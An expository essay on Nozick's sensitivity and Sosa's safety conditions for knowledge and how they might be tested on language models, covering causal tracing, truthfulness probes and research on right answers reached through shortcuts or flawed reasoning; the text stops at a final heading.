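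In 1981 the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed that to know something is to track the truth about it. In the first version of his analysis, as Oxford Bibliographies (2020) gives it, a person knows that $p$ if $p$ is true, the person believes it, and two conditionals hold. Write $B(p)$ for "the person believes that $p$" and $\Box\!\!\rightarrow$ for "if the first were so, the second would be so". The conditionals are

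$$\text{sensitivity: } \neg p \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; \neg B(p), \qquad\qquad \text{adherence: } p \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; B(p)$$

Sensitivity means the person would not believe $p$ if it were false, and adherence means they would believe it if it were true. Philosophers evaluate these conditionals with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been, ranked by how close (that is, how similar) they are to the actual world. A belief is sensitive if the person does not hold it in the closest world where it is false.

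The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* uses Bertrand Russell's stopped clock to illustrate the problem. Someone looks at a clock at noon and believes that it is noon. The clock reads twelve, but it stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The belief is true and reasonable, but it isn't sensitive, because the person would still have believed it was noon if they had looked five minutes later.

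Adherence rules out a different weakness, in which someone believes the truth but could easily have missed it. On David Lewis's standard account of these conditionals, any true belief would satisfy adherence automatically, because the actual world is the closest world to itself. Nozick rejected that part of the account and also considered other close worlds.

### The grandmother and the rubbish chute

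Nozick saw that the sensitivity condition needed to be revised. In his example, a grandmother sees that her grandson is well when he visits. If he were ill, the family would tell her he was well to spare her worry, and she would believe them. So she would believe he was well even if he weren't, but she surely knows he is well, because she is looking at him. Nozick's solution was to consider only what she would believe using the same method. She formed her belief by looking, so what she would have believed on her family's word doesn't count.

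Zhao (2025), in *On Mentioning Belief-Formation Methods in Sensitivity Subjunctives*, shows that it matters where the method goes in the condition. With $M$ for "the person uses method $M$" and $B_M(p)$ for "the person believes $p$ through $M$", the two options are

$$(\neg p \wedge M) \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; \neg B(p) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \neg p \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; \neg B_M(p)$$

In the first version, we consider the closest world where the grandson is ill and she looks at him. In the second, we consider the closest world where he is ill, whatever she does there, and check whether she believes by looking that he is well. Both give the right result in the original story. But suppose her eyesight is so bad that she could mistake a sick person for a healthy one. Her true belief is now lucky, and it doesn't count as knowledge under the first version. It still counts under the second,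 because if he were ill she would be relying on her family and couldn't misjudge him by sight.

The first version has trouble with ordinary predictions. In a case from Ernest Sosa, Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down a chute and a few moments later believes that it is in the basement. The chute is well maintained and has never failed, so Ernie seems to know this. If the bag had not arrived, it would have been because it snagged on the way down, and Ernie would still have believed that it was in the basement.

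Some defenders of sensitivity reply that a snagged bag is a remote possibility. In the closest world where the bag isn't in the basement, Ernie got distracted and never dropped it, or a sign told him that the chute was closed. Zhao answers that in those worlds Ernie does not use his actual method, which includes seeing the bag go down, so the reply works only for the second version, which attributes bad eyesight to the grandmother. Kelly Becker and Sherrilyn Roush suggest instead that Ernie knows only that the bag is very probably in the basement. Zhao finds this implausible, because we ordinarily think we know that the sun will rise tomorrow, not just that it probably will.

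### Safety, and why it is not sensitivity reversed

In 1999 Sosa proposed replacing sensitivity with safety:

$$B(p) \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; p$$

Sosa calls a person's belief that $p$ safe when the following holds: if the person believed $p$, $p$ would be true. He means this to cover all nearby possible worlds where the person believes $p$, since otherwise every true belief would be safe.

Safety and sensitivity are different conditions, though safety looks like the contrapositive of sensitivity. In elementary logic, "if A, then B" is equivalent to its contrapositive, "if not B, then not A", but conditionals about what would have happened don't follow this rule. In Lewis's example, "If Boris had gone to the party, Olga would still have gone" can be true even though Boris would have gone if Olga had stayed away.

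The rubbish chute case shows that a belief can be safe without being sensitive. Ernie's belief is safe if it is true in all the nearby worlds where he holds it, and if the chute is reliable enough, the bag arrives in all of them. To check sensitivity, we look at the closest world where Ernie drops the bag and it doesn't arrive, however distant that world is. He still believes there that it arrives, so his belief is not sensitive.

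A belief can also be sensitive without being safe. In an example adapted from Alvin Goldman, Mary takes her temperature with an unreliable thermometer that happens to show the correct 38°C. Her belief is sensitive because, in the closest world where her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief about her temperature. But it isn't safe, because in other nearby worlds she reads the thermometer and gets a wrong temperature.

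In Timothy Williamson's version, someone who knows could not easily have been wrong in a similar case, and a single false belief in a close case is enough to rule out knowledge. Duncan Pritchard's version requires the belief to be true in all the very close possible worlds where the person forms it in the same way, but only in most of the other nearby ones.

Most epistemologists now reject sensitivity, mainly because of sceptical scenarios. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes George, who can see his hands. His belief that he has hands is sensitive, since he would notice if he had lost them. He also believes that he isn't a handless victim of a deceiving demon, but this belief is insensitive because the demon would make him hold it anyway. Sensitivity therefore implies that George knows he has hands but doesn't know that he isn't such a victim, which sounds absurd. Safety avoids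 this if no such demon exists in any nearby world. This is a serious objection to using sensitivity to define knowledge, but it has little bearing on whether a language model inferred a birthplace from a name.

### Fake barns and red barns

Henry is driving through a county full of façades that look like real barns from the road. He happens to look at the only real barn and believes he is seeing a barn. He has good eyesight and he is right, but most people hesitate to say that he knows. Safety explains this hesitation, because he could easily have looked at a façade and falsely believed the same thing.

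Whether Henry's belief is sensitive depends on the details. If nobody could have built a façade on that particular spot, then without the barn he would have seen an empty field and would not have believed he saw a barn, so his belief is sensitive. Saul Kripke supposed that the real barn is red and that all façades are green. Henry's belief that he sees a red barn is then sensitive, but his belief that he sees a barn might not be, since a green façade could have stood there instead. He would then know that there is a red barn without knowing that there is a barn. Wolff (1998) notes that Nozick himself pointed out a similar consequence in *Philosophical Explanations*, that one could know "$p$ and $q$" without knowing $q$, which many philosophers consider enough to refute his account.

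According to Zhao, several defenders reply that the problem disappears once we take into account how a belief is formed. If Henry believes that there is a barn because he sees a red one, a green façade would not have produced the belief in that way, so his beliefs that there is a barn and that there is a red barn are both sensitive. But this implies that he knows both, although the original intuition was that he knows neither.

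Kripke's case also raises a difficulty for Sosa's version of safety. Since no façade is red, Henry could not easily have been wrong in believing that he sees a red barn. To rule out knowledge here, the safety condition has to cover his possible mistakes about other barns as well as that one belief.

Even the plain version of the case is vague, because Henry may never have been going to drive as far as the nearest façade. Williamson accepts that in such cases our judgement of which worlds are close may depend on whether we already think Henry knows. He can accept this because he isn't trying to define knowledge in other terms, but it is a problem for anyone designing a test, who has to decide which changes are small before finding out whether the subject knows.

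### The lottery ticket

Suzy holds a lottery ticket. The draw has taken place, but she hasn't heard the result. She believes from the odds alone that her ticket lost, and it did. Few people would say that she knows this, even if the chance of winning was one in ten million. The sensitivity condition directly implies that she doesn't know, since she would have believed the same thing if she had won.

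Safety can give it only if a very improbable event can happen in a nearby world. Pritchard thinks it can. Assa (2026) explains in *The Epistemic Risk of Risk* that an improbable event can still be close if a small change would bring it about. Suzy would have won if a few balls had fallen differently.

The objection is that nearly every belief about the future has some small chance of being false, as Ernie's does because his bag could snag. If each such chance means the belief is false in some nearby world, we know almost nothing about the future. Zhao answers that if the bag could easily have snagged, we would no longer be so sure that Ernie knows.

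Williamson responds that safety depends on whether a belief is false in any nearby world, not on how probable error is. Suppose someone believes 1,000 independent claims, each with a 99.9% chance of being true. The small risks add up, so the chance that all the claims are true is only $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. But if none of the claims is false in any nearby world, the whole list is true in every nearby world. Safety is therefore harder to measure, because it can't be inferred from a probability.

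### Can someone know without being safe?

In a case from Juan Comesaña, Judy gives every guest the same correct directions to a Halloween party, but if Michael turns up, the party will move. One guest almost comes in a very realistic Michael costume but chooses another. Judy tells him where the party is, and he believes her. Comesaña holds that the guest knows where the party is, even though he could easily have worn the Michael costume and been deceived.

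A defender of safety can reply that the world with the Michael costume is close in some respects but not in the one that matters for knowledge. This reply would be more convincing if it came with an independent account of which respects matter.

Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh offer a similar case. Someone drinks pure water and believes that it is pure. The person standing next to them has just won a lottery, but would have poisoned the glass with something tasteless if they had lost. Williamson replies that drinking pure water and drinking poisoned water are different bases for a belief, so the error the drinker would have made in the second case doesn't make the actual belief unsafe. *Global Safety* objects that seeing a barn and seeing a façade should then be different bases too, and the safety condition would no longer imply that Henry lacks knowledge. Williamson could insist that the difference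 between seeing a barn and seeing a façade is smaller, but he would first have to decide who knows.

Some philosophers have given up on both conditions. Dacela (2019), in *Are Modal Conditions Necessary for Knowledge?*, argues that neither is necessary and that no new ranking of worlds can fix the problem cases. Sosa no longer relies on safety alone and requires knowledge to come from the exercise of a competence. These counterexamples are a serious problem for anyone who wants exact conditions for knowledge. But a test for lucky answers is still useful if most answers that fail it are lucky, even if a few are known, as in the Halloween case.

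### Arithmetic and other truths that could not have been false

The conditions also fail for truths that hold in every possible world. In an example from *Global Safety*, Paige multiplies 12 by 13 on a calculator and believes the answer it shows, 156. The calculator is broken and produces numbers at random, so she doesn't know the answer. But her belief is safe, because 12 × 13 is 156 in every possible world and she cannot believe it falsely. Sensitivity can't be checked, because it depends on what she would believe if 12 × 13 were not 156. Nozick accepted that sensitivity does not apply to such truths.

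The same thing happens with ordinary facts that could not easily have been different. Fred is colour-blind and believes that the frog in front of him is green. All the frogs in the area are green because of their evolutionary history, and frogs of another colour could not easily have got there. His belief is therefore true in every nearby world, even though he can't tell green from red.

The fix is to ask whether the same method could easily have given a false answer to a similar question. Paige's calculator could easily have shown 146, and Fred could easily have called a red object green. In his later version of safety, Pritchard counts every belief the person forms on the same basis. Williamson counts beliefs in similar propositions formed on similar bases.

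It is hard to say how much similarity is required. If "using one's eyes" is a single method, then every optical illusion counts against every belief based on sight. But a very narrow method makes the repair useless. Sofia points to an apple in a bowl and believes that it is an apple. The apples are real, but all the other fruit is plastic. If her method is "looking at something that looks like an apple", she could not easily have gone wrong and her belief is safe, although she would have taken a plastic pear for a real one. *Global Safety* proposes counting the beliefs that someone forms with the same reliable ability while pursuing the same inquiry. This is clearer than "similar", but someone still has to decide what the inquiry is.

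### Roush's rates

Roush, in her 2005 book *Tracking Truth*, replaced Nozick's possible worlds with conditional probabilities. Both of the following have to be high:

$$s = P(\text{not } B(p) \mid \text{not } p), \qquad a = P(B(p) \mid p)$$

The first, $s$, corresponds to sensitivity and the second, $a$, to adherence. She also allows someone to know a thing without tracking it directly if it follows from something they do track. Zhao objects that this doesn't help Ernie, since the chute's perfect record does not logically imply that this bag arrived.

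Rates are easier to measure than distances between possible worlds. Suppose 100 people have Swedish-looking names, and 90 of them were born in Sweden. One model uses only the name and always answers "Sweden". Another mostly recalls where people were born. It answers "Sweden" for 81 of the 90 born there. For the ten born elsewhere, it gives the right country for nine and answers "Sweden" for one.

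| | Goes by the name | Mostly recalls |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Adherence rate $a$ | 90/90 = 1.00 | 81/90 = 0.90 |
| Sensitivity rate $s$ | 0/10 = 0.00 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| Share of "Sweden" answers that are right | 90/100 = 0.90 | 81/82 = 0.99 |

The models have the same accuracy, but the sensitivity rate separates them completely. The last row is the closest thing to safety that can be counted in this way, and it separates them much less. If $\pi$ is the share of people born in Sweden, that row equals

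$$P(p \mid B(p)) = \frac{a\pi}{a\pi + (1-s)(1-\pi)}$$

When $\pi$ is close to 1, this is close to 1 even if $s$ is zero. Suzy's belief about her ticket is an extreme case. A language model can likewise be right 364 times out of 365 by answering "no" whenever it is asked whether a stranger was born on 14 November.

The table also applies Roush's probabilities loosely. They concern one proposition, such as where Lindgren was born, but the table's counts cover 100 people. The counts are evidence about the answer for Lindgren only if the model handles questions about the others in the same way.

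### What the conditions mean for a language model

To apply any of these ideas to a model, a researcher has to find proxies for belief, method and nearby worlds.

| In the theory | In a language model | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | The model's answer, or high confidence in it compared with the alternatives | Greedy decoding turns a slight preference into a fixed answer |
| Method | Recall, a shortcut, a random guess or a calculation | The answer doesn't show which one the model used |
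| Nearby worlds with the same fact | Rewordings, other sampling seeds, other training runs, similar questions | No agreed limit on how different they may be |
| Nearby worlds with a different fact | Changed text in training or in the prompt | Retraining is costly, and a changed prompt may change the method |

(A sampling seed is the number that fixes the random choices when a model samples its answer. A new training run could start from different random weights or present the text in a different order.)

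Whether a model seems to have a stable belief depends on the stand-in used for belief. Suppose a model gives "Sweden" only a slightly higher probability than other countries. If its answer counts as its belief, the belief looks stable under greedy decoding, but if belief requires high confidence, the model has no belief about the country.

Sosa's version of safety is almost useless here, because a belief fails it only if the model could easily have held that same belief falsely. Suppose a model answers "Sweden" to one wording of the question about where Lindgren was born and "Norway" to another. She was born in Sweden, and rewording the question doesn't change that, so the belief that she was born there meets Sosa's condition even though the model could easily have answered "Norway". The answer "Norway" is a false belief in a different proposition. It counts against adherence, and against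 the wider versions of safety that Pritchard and Williamson adopted for arithmetic. Settled facts therefore raise the same problem as 12 × 13, and a safety test for models has to count every false answer that the method could easily have produced.

Even that is too weak if the test only rewords the question. A model that bases its answer on how the name looks will answer "Sweden" however the question about Lindgren is worded. Its mistakes will appear only when it is asked about other people, such as someone with a Swedish name who was born in Finland. Whether those mistakes count against the answer about Lindgren depends on whether the model used the same method for both, as in the case of Paige's calculator.

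Testing for sensitivity requires changing the fact itself. Reynolds (2026) points out in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* that once training is over, a new fact cannot affect the output of a system that works only from text it has already learned. Searches, sensors and tools can supply new facts, but a model answering from memory uses none of these. If its weights stay fixed, it would still answer "Sweden" even if Lindgren had been born elsewhere, so by that standard no recalled answer is sensitive.

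That standard is too strict, and we don't apply it to people. If a friend's birthday had been in June instead of May, you would have heard "June" and remembered that. Similarly, we can ask what a model would have answered if Lindgren had been born in Norway and its training text had said so. A model that recalls the fact would answer "Norway", while one that guesses from her name would still answer "Sweden". Testing this requires training a model on altered text, which is practical for small models and invented facts but expensive for large models.

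Stating the changed fact in the prompt takes much less work, but it has the same problem as the grandmother case. A model that answers "Norway" after reading that Lindgren was born there is using what it just read. We learn little from this about how it answered when it had only the question, just as we learn little about the grandmother's eyesight from her trust in her family. Changing the prompt is a fair test when the model originally got its answer by reading the prompt, for example when it answers from a document.

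The grandmother's case has a closer parallel in training. Suppose a model actually recalls Lindgren's birthplace, but if she had been born in Norway, no text would have mentioned it, and the model would have guessed "Sweden" from her name. Unless we hold the method fixed, the model's actual recall counts as insensitive. To hold it fixed, a researcher must be able to tell recall from a shortcut.

### Rival definitions, and whether models have beliefs at all

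Researchers who ask what language models know rarely start from these conditions. Fierro and colleagues adapt five definitions of knowledge from philosophy to language models, and neither safety nor sensitivity is among them. One defines knowledge as a true belief that fits everything that follows from it. Another defines it as justified true belief, which they credit to Nozick, although his tracking analysis doesn't require justification. The other three define it as a basic state that can't be broken down further, as a belief that comes from intellectual virtue, and as a belief that leads to correct predictions about related matters.

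Whether a model knows something can depend on the definition. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B Instruct about platypuses, and it answered that they are mammals and that they lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. The model doesn't know that platypuses are mammals under the first definition, because its beliefs contradict one another. It does know under the predictive definition, which tolerates some inconsistency, and under the justified definition, because it could give a correct explanation.

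Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. The definition based on intellectual virtue won agreement from 62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists. It is probably the closest of the five to the modal conditions, since it also excludes truths that someone reaches by accident. They suggest testing it on a model by looking for separate internal mechanisms for recalling and guessing. When asked whether language models know anything now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of the computer scientists said no and 34% said yes.

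All of these definitions, except the one that treats knowledge as basic, start from belief, and language models may not have beliefs. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) gives an argument that the internal states of a model that has only learned to predict text are not beliefs, even if they represent the world. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas imagining something false is not a mistake. The standard for the model's states is how well they help predict the text, so a false but simpler picture of the world would not be defective if it predicted the text better.

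Hofweber and colleagues reply that the argument does not cover every model. Developers usually train a model further on human ratings of its answers, and those ratings can reward truthfulness. Truth can then become part of what the internal states are for, and the states can become beliefs. If so, a probe might detect beliefs in a chat model but not in the pretrained model it came from, even if the hidden states look much the same. The reply is weaker where raters reward answers that merely sound true, since truth is then still not the standard.

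We can also use the conditions without settling the question. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) applies terms from the theory of knowledge to language models based on measurable features of their outputs, whether or not the terms apply in a deeper sense. The modal conditions suit this approach because $B(p)$ can mean "the model answers $p$". Mary's thermometer has no beliefs, but we can still ask whether it would have shown 38°C if her temperature had been 39°C.

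## Whether recall and shortcuts differ inside the model

Safety and sensitivity both depend on how a model reached its answer, which its hidden states might reveal. If recalling Astrid Lindgren's birthplace and inferring it from her name produce different hidden states, a probe with suitable training labels could tell them apart. Otherwise, no choice of labels will help. Cheang and colleagues found that the hidden states for associated errors are much like those for right answers, so those for shortcuts might resemble those for recall too.

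### Sorting answers by how the model produced them

Most studies of how models recall facts treat every right answer as recall. Saynova and colleagues checked this assumption on CounterFact, a widely used set of factual prompts. Its standard "known" subset contains 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. They found that 510 of these prompts contain a cue that could have produced the answer without recall of the fact. The cue was the wording of the prompt in 335 cases, a person's name in 155 and both in 20. One prompt ends with "plays the sport of ice", which leads to "hockey" whoever the player is.

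A shortcut was available in these 510 cases, but the model did not necessarily use it. In 338 of them, the subject had more than 1,000 Wikipedia page views, the researchers' cut-off for facts the model has probably memorised, so the model may have recalled the answer instead. But the filters also miss some shortcuts. Only about 478 prompts, or 40%, had both a well-known subject and no visible cue.

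Saynova and colleagues then built new datasets, called PRISM, for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. They used seven relations, such as place of birth and citizenship, each with at least five wordings, and sorted the models' completions with three criteria:

- **Fact completion.** The model has to name something of the right type, such as a place. A completion like "the" counts as ordinary text.
- **Confidence.** A confident answer is among the model's top three predictions for at least five wordings. An answer that appears for only one wording counts as guesswork.
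- **No shortcut.** The answer must not share text with the subject, follow from the person's name or follow from the wording alone. To check for a name cue, the researchers had the model complete a sentence about the country where the name is common. To check the wording, they replaced the subject with "He", "She" or "It".

An answer counts as recall if it is right and confident, triggers none of the shortcut filters and is about a subject with more than 1,000 page views. To get clear examples of shortcuts, the researchers invented people, companies and towns, and checked that none of the names appeared in Wikidata. GPT-2 XL completes "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" with "Japan", although it cannot have memorised a fact about someone who does not exist.

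### What causal tracing found

Causal tracing is a method for finding the parts of a model that an answer depends on. The researcher first runs the prompt normally and records the probability of the answer. They then run it again with random noise added to the subject's name at the input, which usually makes the answer less likely. In further runs, they keep the noise but restore the model's internal activity at one token and layer to its value from the first run. If the answer becomes likely again, that part of the model carries information the answer depends on.

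Saynova and colleagues measured the share of the lost probability that each restoration recovered:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{noised}}}{|P_{\text{normal}} - P_{\text{noised}}|}$$

Suppose noise lowers the probability of "Singapore" from 60% to 10%, and one restoration raises it to 40%. The restoration recovers 30 of the 50 percentage points lost, so its effect is 0.6. Dividing by the drop keeps answers with high probabilities from dominating the average.

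They also blocked attention from the subject to the final token, as Geva and colleagues had done. The table gives the results for GPT-2 XL.

| How the model answers | Example | Where restoring has most effect | Probability lost when the subject is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Thomas Ong is a citizen of *Singapore* | Middle layers, at the end of the subject's name | About 80% |
| Shortcut | Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of *Japan* | No single place | Little or none |
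| Guesswork | Sonar Kollektiv originated in *Russia* | Late layers, at the final token | About 40% |
| Ordinary text | Nara also enjoyed success in *the* | Late layers, at the final token | About 7% |

Only recall produced the pattern that earlier researchers had taken as typical of factual answers. When Saynova and colleagues mixed recall, shortcuts and guesswork in roughly equal parts, the average still looked like recall, although two thirds of the examples were shortcuts or guesswork. The same could happen with a correctness probe, which learns from a similar mixture.

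Answers in the guesswork group depend considerably on the subject, and some are informed. For example, GPT-2 XL gave Haydn Bendall's place of origin as England, and the reference answer was Essex, which is in England.

To test whether the patterns identify individual cases, the researchers trained a small neural network to sort prompts into the four groups from their causal tracing results. Its accuracy was 73% to 78%, compared with 25% for chance. For Llama 2 7B, it labelled 218 of 250 cases of recall correctly and labelled only 23 of 250 shortcuts as recall. It was less reliable for GPT-2 XL, where it labelled 52 of 250 cases of recall as shortcuts.

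This is the most direct evidence that recall and shortcuts differ inside a model, but it does not show that an ordinary probe can separate them. The network used the results of many altered runs of each prompt, whereas a probe uses the hidden states from one normal run. The test may also have been easier than it looks, because GPT-2 XL's 1,322 recall prompts came from only 191 facts. Unless the researchers put all the wordings of a fact in the same split, the network could have trained on one wording and been tested on another.

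### Invented people and famous ones

A more serious problem is that the recall and shortcut groups differ in other ways. The subjects in the recall group are all real and fairly well known, while those in the shortcut group are invented. A network that detected only whether the subject appeared in the model's training data would separate the two groups well. The groups also differ in the model's confidence. Saynova and colleagues found that their results changed with the answer's probability, and that less probable answers depended more on the final token.

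The shortcut group also contains no right answers, because the people in it are invented and there are no facts about them to get right. PRISM therefore never compares a recalled right answer with a lucky one. It would probably leave out Lindgren altogether. She is a real person, so she would not fit in the shortcut group, and the name filter would very likely exclude her from the recall group because her name sounds Swedish.

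A fairer comparison would keep the subject familiar and vary only whether the model had seen the fact. Using fictional profiles like those of Wang and colleagues, researchers could train a model on a person's employer and university but leave out the birth city, which the surname would still suggest. To answer correctly, the model would have to infer the birth city of someone it had read a good deal about. If the hidden states still differed from those for recalled cities, familiarity with the person could not explain the difference.

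### Causal tracing in newer models

GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and the Llama 2 models from 2023, so the patterns may not hold in newer models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* repeated causal tracing on 17 models. Llama 3.2 1B showed GPT-2 XL's pattern, a peak in the early feed-forward networks at the end of the subject's name. The Qwen-based models rely more on early attention, with its effects concentrated in the fourth layer, so a recall detector that looked for GPT-2 XL's pattern could fail on them. But the researchers selected 100 right answers per model without checking which came from shortcuts, so their results don't show whether shortcuts look different in these models.

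Recall may not have a single location even within one model. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B for small sets of layers that were enough to produce a fact. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they let the chosen layers process Merkel's name and gave the other layers hidden states from the same sentence about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", the chosen layers were enough.

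On average, Llama had extracted the necessary information from the name by about layer 5, and Qwen by about layer 8. In roughly 80% of cases, the researchers also found a second, usually deeper, set of layers that could extract it. It is unclear whether the models use these alternative layers in normal operation. If they do, a missing signal in the usual layers would not prove that an answer came from a shortcut.

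Hochman and colleagues also took their prompts from CounterFact and kept those the models answered correctly. Merkel's mother tongue is easy to guess from her name, so some of the alternative routes could be shortcuts that lead to the same answer as recall. A model could even use both at once, and then there would be no simple way to say which one produced the answer.

### Signals from the question and from the answer

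*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* approaches the problem from the probe's side. Its researchers trained after-answer probes on 12 models, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen3 models, and tested whether the probes' verdicts depended on the question. In "What is the capital of South Carolina?", the key words are "South Carolina" and "capital". The researchers blocked attention from these words to everything after them, up to the layer that the probe reads. If the probe's verdict changed, they called its signal question-based, and otherwise answer-based. (Their own terms are "question-anchored" and "answer-anchored".)

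They checked the division in two further ways. First, for correct answers, they replaced the key words of each question with those from another question. The probe's verdict changed much more often for question-based cases than for answer-based ones. Second, they removed the question and ran only the answer through the model. The probe's scores changed substantially for question-based cases but hardly at all for answer-based ones. This second result is weaker support for the division than it appears, because removing the question does much the same thing as blocking its key words.

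The models' answers were right more often in question-based cases, which also involved more popular subjects. The researchers conclude that the probe's signal comes mostly from the link between question and answer when a model has stored the relevant fact, and mostly from patterns in the answer when it has not. A second probe predicted which kind of signal was in use from the unaltered hidden states, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.93 across three models and four question sets.

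However, the way they defined the groups could alone produce some of these results. Suppose a probe judges 100 answers right and 100 wrong, and blocking the question lowers every score enough that the probe judges all 200 wrong. Only the first 100 verdicts change, so those answers count as question-based and the rest as answer-based, even if the probe used the same signal for all of them. Since the probe's verdicts are usually correct, the question-based group would contain more right answers and more popular subjects. The second probe could also tell the groups apart easily, because they would differ in a verdict that the first probe computed from the same hidden states.

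This probably isn't the whole explanation. Before sorting the cases, the researchers measured how strongly attention to the question influenced the probe's decision, and the values formed two clusters, one of them near zero. The division is also useful in practice. On the PopQA questions, an ordinary probe for Llama 3 8B had an AUROC of 0.887. Combining two probes, each trained for one kind of signal, raised this to 0.921, while combining two ordinary probes gave only 0.891.

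The two kinds of signal, if there are two, differ in what the probe's output depends on, not in how the model produced its answer, so they don't correspond to recall and shortcuts. For example, a model might infer "Sweden" from Lindgren's name instead of recalling it. A probe that responds to the match between the name and the country uses a question-based signal in either case.

An answer-based signal is hard to interpret for a different reason. If the answer is only "Sweden", a probe that doesn't use the question can't be detecting a stored fact about where Lindgren was born, though it might detect that "Sweden" is often right. But if the model writes "Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden", the answer contains the whole claim, so the probe could be detecting the stored fact without the question.

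A rare subject also doesn't mean that the model lacks the fact. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* uses popularity as one measure of what a model knows, but according to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), recall is the main obstacle to factual answers. A model may have stored a fact about an obscure author but be bad at retrieving it.

### Names, associations and namesakes

Saynova and colleagues found that shortcuts differ from recall inside the model, while Cheang and colleagues found that false associations resemble recall. These findings are compatible if the internal signals mainly reflect how much the model has stored about the subject. Errors from false associations mostly concern famous people, as recalled answers do, whereas PRISM's shortcuts concern people about whom the model has stored nothing.

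Some of Cheang and colleagues' evidence for their view does not depend on how they sorted the errors. Besides blocking attention, they corrupted the hidden states at the subject's name and at the final token. Corrupting either one affected associated errors about as much as right answers, and unassociated errors much less. However, *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found a slightly different pattern across layers when a model recalled a wrong fact, so models may not process associated errors exactly as they do right answers.

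When Saynova and colleagues looked at name shortcuts separately, blocking attention from the subject lowered the answer's probability only slightly. For shortcuts based on the prompt's wording, it raised the probability. The small effect for names is puzzling, since the model must somehow get "Japan" from "Hirashima Hideyoshi". Information may have leaked between tokens, a problem Geva and colleagues warn about, because Saynova and colleagues blocked only nine layers at a time and the name came first in every prompt.

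If this result holds up, guessing from an unfamiliar name and drawing on associations with a famous person are different processes inside the model. But the distinction is less clear when an unfamiliar name resembles a famous one. GPT-2 XL associated two invented people, Nina Schopenhauer and Roch Chagnon, with philosophy and anthropology respectively. Saynova and colleagues suggest that it may have confused them with the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer and the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon. That would be a shortcut, because the model has no information about Nina, but it would work by retrieving a fact about Arthur.

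*Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) uses this deliberately. It has language models list famous people who share a name, then combines their nationalities into a prediction. This method was right 81.7% of the time across 99 countries, well above the accuracy of asking the models directly. The models did this in explicit steps, so the result doesn't show that they do it internally when they answer at once. But if they do, a probe for retrieval would give a high score to a lucky answer about someone absent from the model's training data, because the model would have retrieved information about famous people with the same name.

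For the Lindgren question, these studies show at most that hidden states can help distinguish a familiar subject from an unfamiliar one. Neither Saynova and colleagues nor Cheang and colleagues separate recalling her birthplace from inferring it from other facts about her.

### Right results from wrong steps

In reasoning tasks, a right answer is lucky when the model's argument does not support it. The reasoning is at least partly visible, so people can look for the mistake. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) looked for such mistakes in solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote a solution to each question in numbered steps, and 154 of the 237 solutions had the right answer.

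Of those 154, 24 contained an error:

| Kind of error | Solutions |
|---|---|
| In an exploratory attempt, or corrected before the conclusion | 8 |
| In an additional claim that the answer did not need | 7 |
| In a calculation, but too small or too isolated to change the answer | 7 |
| In the argument for the answer itself | 2 |

In one of the last two cases, part of the question was whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when a mute is added to the bridge. The model answered "down" because the amplitude decreases. The frequency does go down, but for a different reason. In the other case, the model had to count how many values in a spectrum lie below 14. It wrongly assumed that the values come in identical pairs. The two values it treated as identical are really about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right. Both cases resemble Gettier's story of Smith,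 who reasons from a falsehood to a conclusion that happens to be true.

On the strictest count, about 1% of the right answers were lucky, although 16% came with some error. At that rate, luck would hardly affect a probe's training labels. But Yeadon and colleagues studied strong models and excluded multiple-choice questions to make guessing harder. Their labels are also uncertain, because two independent reviews, one by physicists and one by language models, agreed on whether a solution contained an error in only 79% of cases. The lead author had to settle 16 of the 24 cases himself.

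Other studies give much higher figures, partly because they count different things. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) analysed 10,734 pieces of reasoning from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, between 50% and 69% of right answers came with reasoning that scored below 0.8 on the paper's scale. This counts any reasoning the scale rates as flawed, so it could include many errors that didn't affect the answer.

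In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of models examined nemotron-3-super's solutions to problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, and separated serious defects from minor ones. Solutions with right answers had an average of 0.99 defects, of which 0.17 were fatal, compared with 4.86 and 2.31 for solutions with wrong answers. So if the panel judged correctly, at most about one in six solutions with right answers had a fatal defect.

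A model can also give a flawed argument for an answer it knows. *GRACE* (2026) tests whether models reason faithfully from a text they are given. Among its traces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still ended in the right answer. In one example, the model ignored the text and used a memorised fact that happened to agree with the reference answer. This recall was a shortcut because the task was to reason from the text. Whether the answer counts as lucky depends on whether we are testing the model's knowledge or its ability to work from the text.

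Written reasoning may also not match the computation behind the answer, as Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge. A model may have worked out the right result internally and then justified it badly. To find out, researchers would need to compare hidden states from sound and unsound solutions that reach the same right answer. Outside researchers can't do this with the three models in the physics study because their developers do not release the weights.

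### What a final-answer label leaves out

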